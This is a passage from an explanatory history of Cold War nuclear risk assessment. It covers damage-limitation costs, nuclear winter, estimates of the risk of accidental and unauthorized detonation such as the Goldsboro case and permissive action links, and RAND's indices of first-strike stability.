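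American missiles aimed at Soviet missiles improved these odds. If the Soviet Union kept three missiles at each site, the United States could offset each extra dollar of Soviet spending with about one dollar of its own. But Soviet planners could put each missile at its own site, which raised the American cost to two or three dollars at the higher levels of survival. They could also put missiles in submarines, which American missiles could not hit. A Soviet effort to limit damage would have fared somewhat worse than the American one, so both countries faced the same problem.

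Kent's full study, finished that September, put the cost of keeping 70% of Americans alive at $28 billion. In the published version, the United States had to spend 80 cents at that level for each additional dollar the Soviets spent, so defence was cheaper. At 90% survival it had to spend $1.70. Kent later explained that the official exchange rate between the ruble and the dollar had distorted these figures. When his team assumed that Soviet missiles cost about as much as American ones, the United States had to spend about $2 per Soviet dollar at 70% survival and about $6 at 90%. Offence was therefore cheaper at 90% survival under both sets of figures, but at 70% the result depended on what a Soviet missile cost.

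The United States had a larger economy than the Soviet Union and could perhaps have spent two dollars for every Soviet dollar. After seeing the revised figures, McNamara replied that critics would point out that 70% survival meant more than 60 million dead. He thought the United States would probably lose such a race and should instead seek a treaty limiting defences, which it later did.

The study therefore supported assured destruction, McNamara's standard for the size of American forces. The standard was easy to meet because cities were hard to defend, and it also limited how many weapons he needed to buy. McNamara's statement to Congress in early 1968 estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill 30% of the Soviet population and destroy 76% of Soviet industry. Doubling the number of warheads would raise those figures only to 39% and 77%. A policy of limiting damage set no such limit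 on buying, since every new Soviet missile was a reason to buy more. Assured destruction did not determine the targets, however, and the American war plan still included attacks on Soviet forces, with an option to strike first on warning of an attack.

### Fire

The subcommittee's staff admitted in 1963 that they had counted only the "known and assessable effects" of nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission had told them that the combined effects of burns, radiation, poor food and lack of medical care needed more study. The subcommittee also left out many victims. In the hypothetical 1958 war, about 600 megatons exploded in Western Europe, North Africa and the Middle East, but the declassified summary gives no civilian death toll for those regions.

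Fire was a larger omission. The heat of a nuclear explosion can start fires over many square miles, and these may merge into a mass fire, which sucks in air from all sides and leaves few survivors, as happened at Hiroshima. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the Stanford scholar Lynn Eden argued that American planners left fire out of their damage calculations for decades. Their interest in blast came from the bombing campaigns of the Second World War, and they had spent years developing ways to predict it. They believed fire depended too much on weather and chance to predict. Eden argued that mass fires are predictable enough to plan for, and that a large weapon would often burn a much wider area than its blast destroyed.

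The January 1964 study fits Eden's account. It concentrated on blast and fallout, and set aside attacks designed to increase heat because there was less confidence in the results. The 1958 report was a partial exception. It estimated that fires would burn 5.7% of US land, while blast would cause structural damage across a little over 4%. If Eden is right, planners who ignored fire asked for more weapons than they needed and predicted too few deaths. Correcting that mistake would strengthen the finding that both sides faced ruin.

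### Nuclear winter

The smoke from those fires might do still more harm by cooling the climate. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published calculations of this effect, which they called nuclear winter, in the journal *Science*. Soot from burning cities would absorb sunlight, heat up and rise above the clouds, where rain could not wash it out, and the ground below would cool. In wars of several thousand megatons, temperatures over land could fall to between −15 and −25°C. They thought that even 100 megatons might cause months of freezing weather if it fell on city centres.

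Congress asked the Pentagon for its view. In March 1985 the department accepted that severe cooling was possible, stressed how little anyone knew about its likely extent, and saw no need to change policy. It argued that the possibility of such cooling was another reason for deterrence, arms reductions and research on missile defence.

The first calculations treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds and no warmth from the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a model that included both and found a milder and shorter cooling, closer to autumn than winter. Turco and his colleagues also lowered their estimates of the cooling in 1990. In 2007 Alan Robock and two colleagues used a modern climate model and found that soot would rise higher and stay up longer than earlier studies had assumed. In their largest case, 150 million tonnes of soot lowered the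 global average temperature by 7 to 8°C for several years.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. A team at Los Alamos simulated a burning urban area in 2018 and found that little soot rose that high, but Robock's group objected that the simulated area contained too little fuel. In 2025 the US National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a study that Congress had requested. It covers each step from the choice of targets to fires, smoke, climate, crops and food supplies. The committee found large uncertainties along the way, including in what would burn and how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, and recommended research to reduce them.

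Nuclear winter matters to the strategic argument because it would harm even an attacker who suffered no retaliation. In every war the subcommittee imagined, the attacker's losses came mainly from the weapons the other side fired back, so a perfect first strike would have spared the attacker. If soot from burning cities can ruin harvests across the Northern Hemisphere, even a perfect first strike would be a disaster for the attacker and for countries that took no part in the war.

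How much a nuclear war would cool the climate depends on the targets. Missile silos in open country have little around them to burn, so an attack confined to them might cause only slight cooling. Real war plans were rarely limited to such targets. In the 1958 report's hypothetical war, American bombers attacked 341 areas, of which 253 were centres of population and industry.

### Did the two governments accept the finding?

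Kennedy's conclusion did not settle American policy. Two months after the stalemate briefing, the subcommittee's staff finished a study of how the United States might fight a nuclear war in a controlled way and end it on acceptable terms. Colonel William Smith reviewed a draft for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and warned that some readers might object that it "makes the unreal seem possible".

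Damage limitation did not disappear either. Kent recalled that McNamara's main policy memorandum of 1964 no longer listed it as an objective, but the State Department study of December 1967 still refers to the Pentagon's "damage-limiting objectives". The study said that mutual deterrence "is here and likely to persist for at least the next decade", and that no mixture of defence and counterforce could fully protect the country. It nevertheless advised against any position that would make it harder to expand defences later. It raised the concern that allies would doubt American promises if the United States could do nothing to protect itself.

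Caroline Milne's *Hope Springs Eternal* (2017) uses archives to examine whether Cold War leaders in the United States and Soviet Union thought mutual vulnerability was permanent. A government that thought so would keep a secure second-strike force and give up first-strike weapons and attempts at perfect defence. Milne concludes that the technical basis for a durable balance existed by the early to mid-1960s, but that neither government reached a steady consensus that it would last. Both kept trying to escape mutual vulnerability by building new forces or changing their nuclear strategy.

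Well-known American events fit this account. The Nixon administration looked for limited ways to use nuclear weapons, President Carter issued a directive in 1980 to prepare for a long nuclear war, and President Reagan began a missile defence programme in 1983 that was meant to make missiles obsolete. In *Book Review Roundtable*, Mahnken credits Brendan Green's history *The Revolution that Failed* with a related challenge to Cold War theories about how mutual assured destruction would affect the competition.

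Efforts to escape mutual vulnerability do not prove that leaders expected to succeed. They might have bought counterforce weapons to reassure allies, to satisfy their armed services or to have something to trade in negotiations. Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", while Reagan was still pursuing missile defences. Podvig read the Soviet records as showing that planners wanted above all to be able to retaliate, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that Moscow was trying to escape. Milne's evidence most strongly supports the more modest claim that knowing about mutual vulnerability did not stop either government from competing. Milne saw a risk of the same pattern between the United States and China, which both seemed to regard mutual vulnerability as a present fact but were unsure that it would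 last.

### The case against accepting mutual vulnerability

Some strategists thought that governments were right to keep trying. In *Victory Is Possible* (1980), Keith Payne and Colin Gray argued that the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war to protect Europe if carrying out the threat meant its own destruction, because Soviet leaders might see that an American president would back down. They wanted weapons aimed at the Soviet leadership and its forces, together with missile defence, air defence and shelters, and suggested that these could hold American deaths to about 20 million. Stewart had similarly argued at RAND, in *Counterforce, Damage-Limiting, and Deterrence* (1967), that deterrence required the enemy to believe that the United States was able and willing to strike first.

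They also asked what would happen if deterrence failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* describes mutual assured destruction as a crude strategy of revenge, with no means of limiting the damage an enemy could do. Others doubted that the Soviet Union shared McNamara's view. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024), which Payne co-founded, draws on the work of James Schlesinger, Secretary of Defense from 1973 to 1975, to argue that American strategy should fit the way America's adversaries think. It adds that belief in a permanent stalemate has not produced "a community of like-minded nuclear powers".

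These are serious objections to assured destruction as a war plan, but they do not show that the United States could have escaped ruin. The figure of 20 million dead is hard to believe given the subcommittee's result for 1968, in which a first strike and very good defences still left 51 million dead. By 1980 the Soviet Union had several times as many warheads as in 1968, and it could have answered new American defences with more missiles.

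Payne and the other critics had a stronger argument where protection was cheap. By the Pentagon's own figures from January 1964, fallout shelters for the whole population would have cost $5.8 billion and saved about a fifth of Americans, roughly 40 million people, in any sizeable Soviet attack. They would have helped as much in an unintended war as in a planned one. Congress never paid for the full programme.

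## How did they judge the risk of accidents and unauthorized use?

In every war that the Net Evaluation Subcommittee imagined, someone in authority had ordered the attack. But a bomb could also explode because a plane crashed, a wire shorted or a soldier went mad. Analysts who studied those risks had to estimate the probability of an accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosion without a past case to work from.

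### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The first such judgement was about whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, and if it released enough, the reaction would heat the surrounding air and spread around the planet. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this could not happen, and Teller and Emil Konopinski worked on the problem during the war. The surviving account is a report they wrote with Cloyd Marvin at Los Alamos in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test.

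The three physicists compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen would produce energy with the rate at which hot electrons would radiate it away. The reaction could spread only if production exceeded loss. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they chose a value near the highest they thought possible, and they exaggerated the danger wherever else they were unsure. Loss still exceeded production at every temperature. The ratio of loss to production, which they called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". They still asked for more work, because the argument was complicated and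 had little experimental support. In 1979 two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, ruled out ignition of the air or the oceans under any circumstances.

There is weaker evidence that the project set a numerical limit on this risk. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, who had directed the wartime project's Chicago laboratory. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of catastrophe had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The 1946 report contains no such probability. In 1976 Bethe denied that there had ever been such a figure and said that ignition was impossible.

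A safety factor measures how far wrong the inputs could be before the conclusion failed. It doesn't give the probability that they are that wrong, or that the physicists overlooked a reaction. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that when a calculation yields a tiny risk, most of the remaining danger may come from the chance that the calculation is wrong. Los Alamos designers made this kind of mistake with the Castle Bravo test in 1954. They expected about 6 megatons and got 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

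### Odds borrowed from natural disasters

Officials could not rule out ordinary accidents on physical grounds, so they asked how many the country should accept. In 1955 staff at the Army's Office of Special Weapons Development took the major American natural disasters of the previous fifty years, worked out what size of nuclear explosion would have done as much harm as each, and plotted frequency against yield. They reasoned that since the country had survived these disasters, it could survive nuclear accidents at a similar rate.

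The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957) gives the Army's figures. A military staff at Sandia Base wrote it, though people often call it a Sandia report, and the Sandia laboratory was a separate organization. The last column below is calculated from the rates.

| Yield of weapon | Acceptable accidents in peacetime | Chance of none in ten years |
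|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | One in 100,000 years | Over 99.9% |
| 1–10 megatons | One in 20,000 years | Over 99.9% |
| 100 kilotons–1 megaton | One in 3,300 years | 99.7% |
| 10–100 kilotons | One in 500 years | 98% |
| 1–10 kilotons | One in 125 years | 92% |
| 0.1–1 kiloton | One in 20 years | 61% |

The 1957 report turned these national rates into limits for a single weapon:

limit per weapon = acceptable accidents per year × years in service ÷ number of weapons

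If the country had 5,000 weapons of between 1 and 10 megatons and kept each for ten years, allowing one accident in 20,000 years would mean allowing each weapon a one in 10 million chance of an accident over its life. The report recommended the same limit for most weapons in storage, counting all causes.

The limit was much looser for weapons that were ready for use. A weapon of more than 10 kilotons on a loaded bomber or a missile launcher could have up to a one in 50,000 chance of exploding by accident over its life, because a stricter standard might make the weapon too unreliable to use. The author assumed that only a tenth of the stockpile would be ready for use, and warned that new ways of operating could make this assumption wrong. Strategic Air Command began keeping armed bombers on ground alert in October 1957, the month the report came out.

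Human error was the weakest part of the estimate. Engineers could calculate how often parts would fail, and some of Sandia's figures for stored weapons were as low as one in a million billion. But the author thought people would cause about ten times as many accidents as faulty parts, and admitted that this ratio came from limited knowledge and "educated guesses".

In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, Stanford engineer Martin Hellman does not endorse the report's premise that a nuclear accident is acceptable if the expected deaths are comparable to those from natural disasters. He also thinks the arithmetic was sloppy. If disasters killed about 500 Americans a year, a limit of one accident in 100,000 years implies that a single bomb would kill 50 million people. But according to the 1957 report, the peacetime rates were only about a tenth of the actual disaster rate, which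 weakens this objection. The implied toll is then 5 million, which is high but conceivable for a very large bomb near a big city.

Hellman's complaint about the time period is stronger. The report's assurances covered ten years, though this was left unstated, and he considers that far too short. At the report's accepted rate for weapons of 1 to 10 kilotons, the chance of at least one explosion over fifty years would be one in three.

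A more serious problem with the comparison is that a weapons accident, unlike a tornado, could start a war. The 1957 report listed the possibility that Americans would mistake an accident for an attack and retaliate, but the table left it out. Hellman calculates that, by the same standard, a war that killed 100 million Americans would be acceptable only once in 200,000 years. If accidents with the 1 to 10 kiloton weapons happened as often as the table allowed, and one in a hundred led to such a war, there would be one every 12,500 years. The table also assumed that only one weapon would explode. The National Security Archive reports that Los Alamos scientists considered in 1960 and again in 1975 whether one accidental explosion might set off other weapons nearby.

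### Iklé's memorandum

Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, wrote the most influential early study of accidental and unauthorized nuclear detonation with the psychiatrist Gerald Aronson and the statistician Albert Madansky. Wellerstein (2018), in *Ikle (RAND), "On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation"*, calls their October 1958 memorandum a key document in the history of nuclear safety. The memorandum covered crashes and technical faults, mistakes by people who handled weapons, and deliberate acts by someone disturbed, disloyal or convinced that war had begun.

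Unauthorized use was a practical possibility. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recalls presenting a new missile warhead to an Air Force safety group in January 1958. The group wrote that anyone who knew the circuits could explode this warhead, or any other the group had examined, with "a handful of equipment, a little time and the intent". It concluded that guards were the main protection.

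No American weapon had produced an accidental nuclear explosion, but Iklé did not find this very reassuring, because most of the record came from bombs whose crews kept the nuclear core separate until shortly before use. A crash could set off the conventional explosive in these bombs but not a nuclear blast. The newer "sealed-pit" weapons had the core permanently inside. Bombers would soon carry them more often, and more people would handle them.

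Madansky approached the question with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief about a risk and revises it as evidence comes in. A simple version shows why growth in exposure matters. Suppose an analyst knows nothing about the chance of an accidental explosion on a flight and treats every value from zero to one as equally likely. After *n* flights without one,

chance of no explosion in the next *m* flights = (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

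If the next decade brings as many flights as there have been so far, the chance of getting through it safely is about one half. If it brings nine times as many, the chance is about one in ten. These estimates start from a belief that is far too gloomy, since it treats a 50% risk per flight as just as plausible as a risk of one in a million, which nobody thought. A more reasonable starting belief would give better odds, but the odds would still get worse as the number of flights grew.

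Iklé proposed locks on the weapons themselves and more use of sensors that would keep a warhead from arming until they detected the motions of a real attack. He also wanted closer screening of people with access to the weapons, and his work helped establish the military's later screening programme.

Sandia was already developing the sensors. After the Air Force group's warning, the engineer Robert Peurifoy had a pair of switches put into the new warhead that closed only under the acceleration of a launch. Someone working on the warhead on the ground would find that acceleration hard to imitate. The Army resisted the idea, fearing that the switches might stop its missiles from working. Air Force officers took offence when Sandia staff called the switches "goofproofers", but the Air Force adopted them, and retrofit kits were ready by August 1959.

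### Coded locks

By 1961 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces and kept many of its own ready to fire within minutes. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) divides the resulting hazards into four groups:

- equipment that fails spontaneously, which the laboratory thought least likely to cause an explosion;
- equipment that fails because of fire, shock, crushing or stray radio signals, a risk it considered small but never negligible;
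- human mistakes, such as connecting the wrong cable;
- deliberate unauthorized acts, including sabotage, psychotic behaviour, seizure by an ally's troops, and a crew's decision to fire after misreading an accident nearby.

The measures that prevented mistakes were less effective against someone trying to cause an explosion. Sandia recommended remotely operated coded switches inside the weapon, casings that would disable it if anyone broke in, and less detailed manuals. One manual, for the B41 bomb, contained complete circuit diagrams, and hundreds of copies had gone out. The laboratory also saw a danger that an enemy might disable much of the American force by interfering with the codes.

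Members of Congress toured NATO bases in late 1960 and saw allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, with a lone American sentry to stop anyone from taking off without permission. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who went with them, took the problem to Sandia, where engineers were working on coded locks. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks, which became known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The early ones kept part of the arming circuit open until someone entered the right number, and later models also disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses.

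Other forces adopted the locks slowly or not at all. Strategic Air Command worried that the codes would not reach its crews in a war. The Navy did not use the locks on its submarine missiles at any point in the Cold War and relied instead on procedures that required several people to act together. According to the National Security Archive, a safety review of the Polaris A-3 missile found that, despite these procedures, a knowledgeable sailor could cause a launch by tampering with the metal shields around certain circuits. The Navy proposed a partial remedy, civilian officials rejected it as inadequate, and the full repair cost millions of dollars.

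### One in a billion and one in a million

A lock controls who can arm a weapon, but engineers also needed to know how safe the weapon had to be in a crash. In 1959 the heads of the three weapons laboratories objected to numerical requirements. They wrote that it was "senseless" to impose such requirements because nobody could afford enough tests to prove that a weapon met them. They preferred design goals, which engineers would assess with the best calculations available.

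The military kept its numerical safety requirements, but by 1967 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the Atomic Energy Commission, thought they were dangerously vague. A typical requirement allowed a one in a million chance of an accidental detonation, but it was unclear whether this meant per year, per weapon or per accident. If it meant per weapon, Stevens explains, a stockpile of 10,000 would give the country a one in a hundred chance of an explosion, which no official could defend. Sandia's designers had meant one in a million for each weapon in each accident.

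In March 1968, Walske issued new limits on the risk of accidental nuclear detonation. They allowed a chance of one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, such as storage and routine handling, and one in a million each time it went through an accident. For 10,000 warheads, the first limit gives a national risk of one in 100,000, which Walske's advisers thought was probably acceptable. The limits covered only faults in the warhead's components, not human error or sabotage. They reflected a judgement about what the country would tolerate and were not evidence that any existing weapon met them.

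Sandia set out to design weapons that were less likely to detonate in an accident. Older bombs armed themselves on receiving a plain 28-volt current, which a damaged aircraft could easily supply. The new designs put a barrier around the parts that fire the weapon. The only path through it was controlled by a "strong link", a switch that opened only for a particular pattern of pulses that stray current was very unlikely to produce. A "weak link", a part essential to firing, would fail permanently in a fire before the strong link gave way. Engineers could test these two properties directly, but they could not run a million plane crashes to measure the risk of detonation.

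The older weapons stayed in service for years. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, told the government that seven types of weapon carried by aircraft needed repair or retirement. Stevens describes the response as mostly delay. Some officials reacted angrily when Sandia staff showed them a board of burned and crushed components. In 1990, after pressure from Congress and reports in the *Washington Post*, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney finally stopped the Air Force from loading one of the most worrying weapons, a short-range missile, on bombers standing alert.

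### Goldsboro

The Sandia Corporation report lists 22 accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and September 1961. In one of them, in 1957, a crewman in a B-36 touched an exposed release cable and dropped a bomb near Albuquerque. The conventional explosive went off in several accidents, but none caused a nuclear explosion.

The closest call on the list came on 24 January 1961, when a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two bombs of about four megatons each. The breakup pulled out the pins that held one bomb's arming rods in place, so the bomb behaved as if the crew had dropped it on purpose. Its battery switched on, its parachute opened, and the arming sequence continued until the bomb reached the ground nearly intact. It did not explode, because its arm/safe switch was still set to "safe". The other bomb's parachute failed, so it did not get as far through the sequence.

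Accounts differ on how many safeguards failed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* says five of six did. Parker Jones, a Sandia safety supervisor who reviewed the accident in 1969, counted four safeguards, of which only the switch had worked. Robert McNamara said in 1963 that "literally the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion. The switch was there for exactly this purpose and it worked, which supports a more favourable reading of the accident. But it was one of the switches that ran on 28 volts, and Jones thought a short circuit during the breakup could credibly have armed the bomb.

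Goldsboro exposed a flaw in how analysts calculated very small probabilities. If four safeguards each fail once in a hundred times and the failures are independent, all four will fail together once in 100 million times. At Goldsboro, the breakup of the aircraft defeated several safeguards at once. If a crash is certain to disable three of the four, the chance of an explosion in that crash is one in a hundred. That figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows how likely a short circuit was. But if it was right for Goldsboro, this single crash carried twenty times the risk that the Army's table allowed over a decade from all weapons between 1 and 10 megatons.

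### Do organizations hide their failures?

By the early 1960s, people were drawing opposite conclusions from this record. In *Accidental War*, Goldstein and Miller describe one school that was almost complacent about the military's safeguards and another that pointed to about 50 known weapon failures, none of which had led to a nuclear explosion.

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, made the fullest case for the pessimistic view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems where parts interact unexpectedly and people have little time to intervene. Backup devices may not help, because they make a system more complicated and can fail along with what they back up. Sagan added the political argument that officers whose careers depend on a clean record have reasons to classify an accident,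 blame a junior technician or leave it out of a report, so their organization learns less than it should.

The crash at Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 shows how a backup meant to prevent a false alarm could have caused one. Strategic Air Command kept a bomber circling near the early-warning radar there so that, if contact with the radar was lost, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a broken telephone line. One of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four nuclear bombs on board. A nuclear explosion would have silenced the radar and the bomber at the same moment, which would have looked to commanders like the start of a war.

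Scholars of "high reliability organizations", such as Todd La Porte, were more hopeful. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and found that organizations can run dangerous systems for years with very few serious failures if they train constantly, reward people for reporting errors and build in several layers of protection. The nuclear record gives them some support. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of American alert practices, says that only one or two things went wrong in most incidents, well short of what an explosion would have required. In 1960 the Pentagon made safety studies compulsory for each weapon system. The reviewers were, as far as practicable, to be people who had not designed the system, and they could file a minority report. The United States ended airborne alert the day after the Thule crash.

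Sagan's claim about concealment and delay has held up well. The documents on Sandia's struggle over the older bombs came out after his book and fit the claim closely. It is harder to establish that an explosion was likely, because Sagan could attribute the lack of one to luck, the optimists could attribute it to good safeguards, and the record fits both explanations.

### How much can a clean record prove?

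The number of years without an accidental nuclear explosion can be used to set an upper limit on the risk. If the chance of an explosion is the same every year, *p*, and each year is independent, the chance of 30 years without one is (1 − *p*)^30. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%, so 30 years without an explosion rule out, at 95% confidence, only an annual risk above roughly 10%. A common shortcut, dividing three by the number of years, also gives 10%. The true risk may have been far lower, but we can't establish that from the record alone.

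Counting weapon-years instead of years does not lower the upper limit on the country's risk. The United States had roughly 20,000 nuclear weapons on average over its first three decades of accident records, which makes 600,000 weapon-years without an accidental nuclear explosion. The shortcut puts the chance of such an explosion at no more than one in 200,000 per weapon per year. For 20,000 weapons, that is again an upper limit of 10% a year.

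The assumption that every year was alike is also wrong. Armed bombers flew on routine airborne alert for only about eight years, and the weapons changed a lot afterwards. Eight quiet years by themselves rule out only an annual risk above about 31%, so the record is least reassuring about the period when the danger was probably greatest.

The Pentagon's official list, published in 1981, includes 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. None caused a nuclear explosion. If each accident carried the same risk, that record rules out a chance of nuclear explosion above about 9% per accident. Walske's limit was one in a million per accident. Confirming it from experience would take about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion, so confidence in it has to come from the weapons' design and tests of their parts.

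## How did they judge the pressure to strike first?

An accidental nuclear explosion could start a war only if a leader then decided to attack. That decision would depend partly on how much the leader expected to lose by waiting. Analysts began to study this pressure to strike first in the 1950s, and by the late 1980s a group at RAND had developed an index to measure it. The index covered weapons in detail but left out panic and the command system leaders would use to give orders.

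### What survives an attack

Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, disputed the common 1950s belief that war had become almost impossible once both sides had hydrogen bombs. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles would still be foolish to attack a United States with ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would probably never arrive. Even if the bombers sat at ten separate bases in extremely strong shelters, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it.

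Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, concluded that a force could deter an attack only with the weapons it would still have afterwards. To retaliate, he wrote, a weapon had to clear six hurdles:

- operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without too many accidents or false alarms;
- survive the enemy's attack;
- receive an order to retaliate, which someone had to be alive to give;
- reach enemy territory;
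- get past the air defences;
- destroy its target despite any shelters.

If four-fifths of the remaining weapons cleared each of the last five hurdles, only about a third would destroy their targets. Designs that did well at one hurdle often did badly at another. Submarines and airborne bombers, for example, were hard to destroy but also hard to get orders to.

Spreading bombers over more bases gave them only limited protection. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps $500 million over five years, and a $16 million missile might destroy it on the ground. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter estimated that the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

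He also criticized the American plan to put Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe. The missiles would be close enough to the Soviet Union for a surprise attack but too exposed to survive one, so Soviet leaders might take them as a sign that the United States meant to strike first. If both countries had such forces, he wrote, they would be like two gunfighters in a Western duel, each of whom could hope to survive only by shooting first.

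Wohlstetter expected the Soviet Union to gain a large capacity for surprise attack in the early 1960s. His forecast was too gloomy because, as the missile gap episode showed, the Soviets built long-range missiles much more slowly than Americans feared. But his test did not depend on the forecast, and analysts kept asking which forces would survive a surprise attack.

### Fear of the other side's fear

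The motive for preemption is fear of an imminent attack. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked at RAND and Harvard, examined whether such fears could reinforce each other even when both sides were rational. He used the example of a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Each might prefer that the burglar simply leave. But the householder may shoot because the burglar might, and the burglar, knowing this, has a reason to shoot first. A small initial chance of attack can grow in this way.

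Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, applied the idea to accidents. He wrote that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." Suppose a nuclear weapon explodes on an American base and nobody knows why. American leaders may suspect an attack. If their remaining weapons could be destroyed within minutes, they must quickly decide whether to launch them or risk losing them. Soviet leaders know this, so they may fear an American attack even if they did not cause the explosion. If the American weapons can survive an attack, American leaders can take time to find out what happened, and Soviet leaders have less reason to fear a hasty response.

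An accident-prone force is therefore not necessarily likely to start a war by accident. Keeping armed bombers in the air might cause more crashes, but their commanders would have less need to react at once to an ambiguous warning. For similar reasons, Schelling preferred forces that could survive an attack even without warning to forces that relied on a quick launch. Better radar might save bombers and missiles, but only if someone was willing to act on its warning.

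The usual idea of deterrence is that a bigger threat of retaliation makes an attack less attractive. A bigger threat to strike first complicates this by making it less attractive to wait. Schelling thought a Soviet leader in a crisis might attack as a precaution, choosing a terrible war over the even worse one he expected if the United States struck first.

Wohlstetter pointed out that some ways of protecting a force, such as dispersal and higher alert, raised the risk of accidents. He praised a procedure that reduced this risk by letting bombers take off on an uncertain warning but requiring them to turn back unless they received an order to continue. A bomber whose radio failed during a false alarm would then go home, whereas if bombers had to continue until recalled, it might have started a war alone. Missiles could not use this procedure because nobody could reliably recall them.

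### An index of first-strike stability

At RAND in the 1980s, Glenn Kent, who had led the Pentagon's damage-limiting study in 1964, tried to measure the pressure to strike first. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compared how badly a side would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited and risked an enemy strike. Standard deterrence studies compared how the Soviet Union would fare if it attacked with how it would fare at peace. Kent thought this was the wrong comparison for a crisis, when leaders might no longer expect peace.

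Kent's RAND memoir gives the formula that he and David Thaler used in 1989. Damage is the share of a country's people, industry and other valued assets that a war would destroy:

cost to one side = damage to itself + 0.3 × (1 − damage to the other side)

If each side lost 70%, the cost to each would be 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.79. The weight of 0.3 means that leaders care more about protecting their own country than about destroying the enemy's. The index then combines four costs:

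index = (US cost of going first ÷ US cost of going second) × (Soviet cost of going first ÷ Soviet cost of going second)

An index of one means neither side would gain by striking first. An index near zero means at least one side could avoid nearly all its losses in a war by starting it.

Kent treated the expected cost of waiting as the cost of going second multiplied by the chance that the enemy would attack. A ratio of 0.6 therefore means that a leader who wanted only to minimize expected cost would strike first if they thought the chance of an enemy attack was above 60%. In a crisis, each leader's estimate of that chance would depend on what the other seemed likely to do, which is the problem Schelling had described.

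### A worked example

*Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (Canavan, 1997), a Los Alamos paper, uses a simpler model in which the two sides are identical, so one ratio covers both. Suppose each has 1,000 missiles in silos and 1,000 "value targets", such as cities and factories. A warhead aimed at a silo has a 60% chance of destroying the missile inside. The attacker aims some warheads at silos and the rest at value targets, and the victim fires all its surviving warheads at the attacker's value targets.

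Extra warheads do less and less additional damage, so the model uses

damage from *n* warheads = 1 − e^(−*n*/1,000)

The cost formula resembles Kent's, but here the weight on damage to the other side is 0.5, and dividing by 1.5 keeps the cost between zero and one:

cost = [damage to itself + 0.5 × (1 − damage to the other side)] ÷ 1.5

In the first case each missile carries three warheads, and the attacker aims 70% of its 3,000 warheads at silos, an average of 2.1 per silo. A missile has a 40% chance of surviving each warhead, so its chance of surviving the attack is 0.4^2.1, or 14.6%. The victim has 146 missiles left, with 438 warheads. In the second case each missile carries one warhead, and the attacker aims 25% of its warheads at silos. These 250 warheads destroy 150 missiles and leave 850. Canavan chose these shares because they roughly minimized the attacker's cost in his model.

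| | Three warheads per missile | One warhead per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's warheads aimed at silos | 2,100 | 250 |
| Attacker's warheads aimed at value targets | 900 | 750 |
| Victim's surviving warheads | 438 | 850 |
| Damage to the attacker | 35% | 57% |
| Damage to the victim | 59% | 53% |
| Cost of going first | (0.355 + 0.5 × 0.407) ÷ 1.5 = 0.37 | (0.573 + 0.5 × 0.472) ÷ 1.5 = 0.54 |
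| Cost of going second | (0.593 + 0.5 × 0.645) ÷ 1.5 = 0.61 | (0.528 + 0.5 × 0.427) ÷ 1.5 = 0.49 |
| Index | 0.61 | 1.09 |

With three warheads per missile, the cost of striking first is about three-fifths that of striking second. With one, it is slightly higher than that of striking second. (Canavan's shortcut for silo survival, meant for heavier attacks, gives a ratio of 1.04 for single-warhead missiles.) The difference comes from how many enemy warheads each attacking warhead destroys. A warhead with a 60% chance of destroying a missile removes 1.8 enemy warheads on average if the missile carries three, but only 0.6 if it carries one. This was an argument for limiting multiple warheads, which negotiators later tried to do.

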